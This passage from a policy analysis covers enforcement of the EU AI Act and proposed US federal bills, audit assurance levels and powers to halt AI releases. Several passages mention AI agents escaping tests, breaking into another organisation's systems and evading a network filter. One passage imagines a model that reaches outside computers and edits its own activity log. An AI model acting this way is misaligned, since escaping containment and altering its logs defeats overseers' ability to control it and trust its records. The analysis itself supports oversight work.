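A developer that skipped its risk assessment might argue that the Commission must evaluate its model before ordering any safeguards. The clause on complying with duties covers those that apply to all general-purpose models but omits the extra duties for systemic risk, and the clause on reducing risk applies only after an evaluation. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without evaluating it first, but officials may hesitate to start with that power.

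The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This is the closest thing in AI law to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because Article 93 does not mention emergency measures and the Commission added them in a procedural regulation.

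Article 93 also gives the Commission no explicit power to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the developer would lose customers, but the order would not prevent an agent from escaping a test in California.

### What a fine could cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies if a developer deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text has only one maximum.

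The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, the limit would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

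For every company above that size, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of the previous year's revenue. The highest single penalty under the American state laws would equal minutes of revenue for the largest developers.

Suppose the invented developer could gain €150 million by skipping its tests and releasing a model early. The maximum fine of €600 million would deter it if the chance of being fined were above 25%. But if the Commission normally imposed a quarter of the maximum, even a certain fine would only cancel the gain. Fast growth also makes the fine smaller relative to the company's current turnover. If turnover had tripled to €60 billion since last year, the maximum fine would be 1% of it.

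Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Lobbying and the Digital Omnibus

Much of the lobbying while the EU was writing the Act concerned general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI told officials that such systems should not count as inherently high-risk. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for them, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a French developer, had warned that strict rules would hold back European companies. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the compromise placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable.

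The pressure continued after the Act became law. In spring 2025 the US government objected to the draft Code of Practice. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that in September Virkkunen still opposed a delay, though the Commission was considering one. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026.

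The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce them | August 2026 | Unchanged |
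| High-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. But the companies had also asked for the delay, and it left people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

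The rules for general-purpose models probably escaped because they were already in force, they applied to relatively few companies, and most of the leading developers had signed the accompanying Code. Similarly, in the American states, Colorado's broad anti-discrimination law gave way while narrower laws on frontier developers survived.

### Pressure from Washington

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A year earlier he had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner in charge of digital rules, from entering the United States.

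The threats did not prevent the Google fine. By September Google had changed how it displayed search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU. If it fined OpenAI and Trump responded with tariffs on European cars, the Commission would have to deal with both disputes, and carmakers and their governments would urge it to compromise.

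### Enforcement to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content.

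On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

In further questions on 6 November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents their agents had caused and which of those had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their agents are doing. The Commission therefore cannot rely on the reporting duty to learn of incidents that developers have missed.

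OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission has not announced any model evaluation, order or fine under these rules.

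### Does the Act cover internal tests?

The two companies have a serious defence, because their agents were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a model had not been released, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply to it.

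The Commission's best reply is that the Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is easier to make about a model that was already on sale when the company tested it again. If the companies win, the EU will be able to regulate what customers can buy but will have little control over dangerous work done before a release.

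OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the attack would be retroactive. That defence would not cover the September incident, in which one of its agents evaded a network filter.

### The AI Office's staff

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in late July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Omnibus gave the Office more to do, including supervising AI systems made by the same company as the model they run on.

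The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the staff may lack. Most of its members are academics, and it held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. But few outside experts are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and the Office has not yet shown that it can use employee-level access well. Even the FAA, with far more staff and decades of experience, relied on Boeing to explain Boeing's software.

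### Hard to repeal, easier to soften

Amending the Act takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and normally the support of 15 of the 27 national governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Companies could leave the White House accord, but they can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers. Trump cannot dismiss the people who enforce it. A commissioner must resign if the Commission's president asks, and Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. It is therefore very hard for any single company or government to rewrite the rule, which makes *R* in the earlier arithmetic very high.

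But the Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months. The Act is evidently not very hard to rewrite when the Commission and most governments agree on a change, and a slowing economy or a trade dispute could lead them to agree on another.

The Commission can also soften the rules without amending the law. Under its guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It can adjust the computing threshold unless Parliament or the governments object. It can accept weak commitments, or investigate so slowly that the result no longer matters.

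Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, suggests how quickly the Commission might enforce the AI Act. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under that law. At that speed, a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 would end in January 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date. Emergency measures could work much faster, but the Commission would have to be willing to confront the US government over them.

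Over the next few years, cautious enforcement is a greater danger than repeal, because nobody needs to repeal a law that the Commission hardly uses. The Act's survival still matters because future commissioners could punish conduct that the current ones, whose term ends in 2029, chose to overlook. The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and each formal request for information restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years.

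As of early December 2026, the EU has weakened the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by postponing them before they took effect. It kept the original dates for the rules on general-purpose models despite lobbying, but those rules are untested as a constraint on developers. The Commission has asked questions and received answers, but no developer is publicly known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of a Commission order.

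## Proposed federal laws and audit designs

No American statute on AI gives an agency the power to order an unsafe model off the market, as the European Commission can. Three bills in the House of Representatives would each give a similar power to a different department. All three have sponsors from both parties, but none had become law by early December 2026. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

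| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor and a licensed verifier, both hired by the developer; the Commerce Department | The Department of Homeland Security | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What they can see | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Incident reports; documents and testimony under subpoena | The model, its training, its safety tests and the plans for its release |
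| What they can stop | Commerce can stop development, release or internal use if a catastrophe is imminent | A model in use, after an incident | A release, until the developer follows the NSA's advice or the NSA misses its deadline |
| Who can remove them | The developer can change its auditor or verifier; the president can dismiss the commerce secretary | The president can dismiss the homeland security secretary | The president can replace the NSA's director |
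| Latest reported step | Sponsor still revising it in November | Introduced in July | Sent to two committees in November |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page draft AI bill in June 2026. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry disliked its "aggressive auditing regime". The sponsors introduced a revised bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee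 to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI agents.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets heavier duties for bigger developers. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year, much as in Illinois. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department.

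The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois audit does not assess. The verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must say so within seven days. The department can order another assessment to check the first, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

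The developer must give the verifier access "upon request", so the verifier could still miss what it does not know to ask for, as the FAA did with MCAS. The developer also chooses and pays the verifier. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the department's rules might later require some corrections. A verdict of "inadequate" may therefore have few consequences unless the danger is also imminent.

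Incident reporting would improve more. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. A year-long violation would cost the company in the earlier example, with $47 billion in annual revenue, at most $365 million, or about 0.8% of revenue. This is far above the state penalties but well below the EU's 3%.

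The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The EU's powers don't explicitly cover internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

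Developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for granting a licence. An administration that disliked the law could therefore keep the hiring requirement from taking effect, without repealing the law, by never licensing a verifier.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

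The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, although "new" could mean that existing laws survive. If the bill passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

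The bill would set a federal ceiling, so states could not go further. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In exchange, the bill would allow daily fines and the suspension of a developer's model, which no state can yet impose. It also appears to leave room for the shutdown power that California is considering, because that power is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report.

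A ceiling makes oversight depend on one department. Suppose lobbyists have a 30% chance of gutting any one law. If the federal law is the only one, there is a 30% chance that all protection is lost. With three state laws alongside it, that chance falls to about 0.8% if the outcomes are independent. The outcomes are not fully independent, since one national campaign can target all four laws, but having several still helps.

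State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, which is a partial substitute. But if the Justice Department sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. The department could then settle cheaply, as critics say it did with Boeing, and a binding settlement could end the state's case too.

By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to make it a floor, which would let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author had not agreed. A reasonable compromise would displace state audits only while federal audits were taking place. If the Commerce Department licensed no verifiers, the Illinois law would apply again.

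### The AI Kill Switch Act

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill for models that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would therefore be exempt. Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

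After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. But the bill may not cover that incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested. The department could argue that an agent inside another company's systems is no longer in a test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a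 case in mind.

In other respects the definition is very broad. It includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so a customer-service model that issued unauthorised refunds might qualify. Officials could therefore find grounds to act against a company they disliked, but they could still be unable to act on an alarming test result before anything had gone wrong outside testing.

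The penalty is up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The company with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in about $129 million a day. If half of that came from the model under the order, the company could pay the full penalty and keep about $44 million a day before other costs. Even with a penalty this large, the department would still need a court to force a determined company to stop.

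### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model before its first release and before releasing a substantially changed version. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the NSA.

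The proposal would close the main gap in Executive Order 14409, which gives testers no power to delay a release. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. A review would take 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

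The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it makes the check depend on how many reviewers the NSA has. If the agency could run four reviews at a time and each took 60 days, it could finish about 24 a year. If developers submitted 48 new or changed models in a year, half could be released without a completed review. A president could weaken the check by moving reviewers to other work.

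The NSA is part of the Defense Department and reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos, so it could be both a developer's customer and its reviewer. The review would also come too late to address dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

### What an AI audit can establish

All three bills rely on somebody being able to judge a model or a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence such a judgement deserves.

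| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems and internal processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet |
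| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Suppose a company claims that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor at the lowest level could test the model the company supplied. At the next level, the auditor might also interview staff and examine training records to see whether customers get the same version. The auditor could rule out that the company was secretly using a more dangerous model internally only at the highest level.

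Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as models, since a model can do harm without being released. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A report on a model would no longer count once the company retrained it.

They also set conditions for the auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that whoever approves the standards should not be able to replace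 the board at will.

They recommend legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, while still allowing victims to claim. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers much more. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct. If a cyberattack cost a company $2 billion but injured no one, the company could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. The verifier might lose its licence, but it would not face lawsuits like those that followed Enron's collapse.

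Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from compulsory audits. Their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach is more persuasive because it limits what their employers could promise clients.

### Who can say no?

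Somebody must be able to act on an audit's findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as an identifiable person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or reverse it in time. Under their definition, that person must also have something to lose by failing to do so. They propose three measures.

A named person would be responsible for every consequential decision, including the choice to leave an AI agent running. Before anyone acted, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. Every agent would have an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. Confidentiality would protect the names of objectors but not those of managers who overrode warnings.

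The second measure would place a supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to halt three actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, who would not answer to any chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, and this measure would add independent funding and the power to halt these actions.

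Each laboratory would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If one model took 120 days to build and 90 to check, and the next took 60 and 100, the reviewers would be falling behind. That would be a warning sign that unanswered questions about one model are accumulating while the company trains the next, though Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that checking must be faster than building. The laboratory would commit in advance to the checks it must finish before taking the next step.

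A company could start by publishing its decision records, its two numbers and a list of who holds which power. A contract would then give the supervisor the right to stop work, and a law would eventually make that right hard to withdraw. Publication is easy to begin but constrains the company very little, because it reveals little to competitors and does not require the company to slow down.

Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted to show that starting small can work, so they coded fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, against their questions about who can say no. They found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. For instance, New York's banks examined and sometimes expelled one another through a clearing house long before bank supervision became law.

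This is good evidence that a complete system need not come first. It is much weaker evidence that one rule usually grows into a complete system, because a list of known mechanisms is unlikely to include single rules that people soon abandoned. If 50 out of 500 such rules survived, all 50 would still have started small, but nine out of ten attempts would have failed. The list also includes the 1987 missile inspections, which needed the consent of two governments. In AI, Anthropic's pause pledge began as one company's rule and ended when competitors did not follow.

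The Credit Suisse case that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe is also a warning about the later steps. The Swiss regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but it did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore ask laboratories to say whether anyone has ever used or tested a power to stop work.

### Objections to audits and stop powers

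Audit science may be too immature to support legal duties. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires more precise risk estimates than anyone can make. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $5 trillion disaster would pass if the chance of disaster were below 0.4%. No current method can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance, which would pass, from a 1% chance, which would fail. A legal standard based on specific safeguards, which auditors can verify, would work better than weighing total benefits against risk.

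Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, subcontracting and teams drawn from several firms. The FRONTIER Act would allow subcontracting and have Congress's audit office report each year on the supply of verifiers. The supply is unlikely to grow enough by itself, because firms have little reason to train people for audits that aren't required. A law could require audits of the few largest developers first and set a firm date for the rest.

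Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or details that would help someone steal a model. This risk is real and grows with every person who has access. On-site reading rules like those in Illinois reduce it. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer impose confidentiality rules on its verifier only if they are narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report any serious limit on what it could see. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify a record's contents but not its existence, so outsiders would at least know that somebody had made a decision and whether anyone had objected.

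Heavy legal duties could entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by reserving its most expensive duty for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. But it may be too lenient on smaller companies, since better algorithms may let them build dangerous models with less computing power. The Commerce Department can raise the act's thresholds but not lower them, and it should be able to do both.

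Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies they watch, especially if they work in the same building for years. The Gujarat reforms would help, but auditors would still be tempted to please a company that might later hire them. The FRONTIER Act usefully threatens verifiers with the loss of their licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. That threat would weaken if only two or three verifiers existed and the government could not do without them.

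The most serious objection is that a president could use a shutdown power to punish a company or protect a favoured one. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for a final order and notice to Congress within three days of any order. It would also be the only law under which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would improve on the process used in June 2026, when officials restricted Anthropic's models under export law without publishing their reasons. But an official could avoid the Act's limits by giving another reason, such as foreign access to the model, and the Act would not have covered the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

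The bill's limits on court review are more troubling. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except in a claim that the law itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A claim that an order punished a company for its public statements might not qualify. Anthropic won its first injunction in San Francisco in 17 days, but under this bill it could lose a model for up to 45 days before a judge in Washington considered such a claim. Congress could fix this by letting courts hear retaliation claims immediately.

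None of the bills deals well with an official who refuses to act. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary may do nothing and need not explain why. Congress could require the secretary to answer every such warning in writing and send a copy to congressional committees. This would constrain favouritism without giving the president any new power.

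### One release, step by step

Suppose Congress passed all three bills, and a developer also signed the contract Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. The developer wants to sell a new model. In three of 100 simulated runs, the model tried to reach outside computers and then edited its own activity log.

The engineer who ran the tests raises an objection on day 1, and it goes into the decision record. If the company fires her, the record remains and California's whistleblower law may let her sue, but the company loses the person most likely to notice the same problem in the next model.

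The head of product owns the release decision, so he can refuse on day 3. The chief executive could replace him with someone more willing to release the model. The record of this change might embarrass the company later, but it would not stop the release.

On day 5 the supervisor stops the release because the model exceeds the capability level in the contract. The chief executive cannot dismiss her, but he can cancel the contract, so how long her refusal holds depends on the notice period. With 30 days' notice, he could remove her by day 35. A year's notice would keep her refusal in force for longer than this release would matter.

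The licensed verifier also decides on day 5 that its last favourable report no longer holds, and it notifies the company and the Commerce Department by day 12. The verifier cannot block the release. The company may replace it, but the department will already have its notice, and the new verifier will know why the company dropped the old one.

The NSA receives the model on day 12 and has until day 72 to review it if it uses its extension. It can insist on better safeguards before the release. If the president replaces the director and the review stalls, the company may release the model without the NSA's approval once the deadline passes, provided the supervisor's stop is no longer in force.

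The commerce secretary could still suspend the model if the danger were imminent. If the president dismissed her first, her successor could decline to act and would not have to tell anyone. If she had already issued an order, it would stay in force unless her successor rescinded it or let it lapse, and the successor would have to tell Congress within seven days of doing either. A judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, could lift an unjustified order but could not impose one that the secretary refused to issue.

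The Department of Homeland Security could act only after the release, once something had gone wrong. If California had adopted its proposed shutdown power, state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, could step in earlier.

The easiest improvement would be to have a review that is still unfinished on day 72 block the release until a judge rules on it, with a short deadline for the ruling. The developer could still get a release through if the government was merely slow, but a president who wanted the model released would have a reason to keep the reviewers working.
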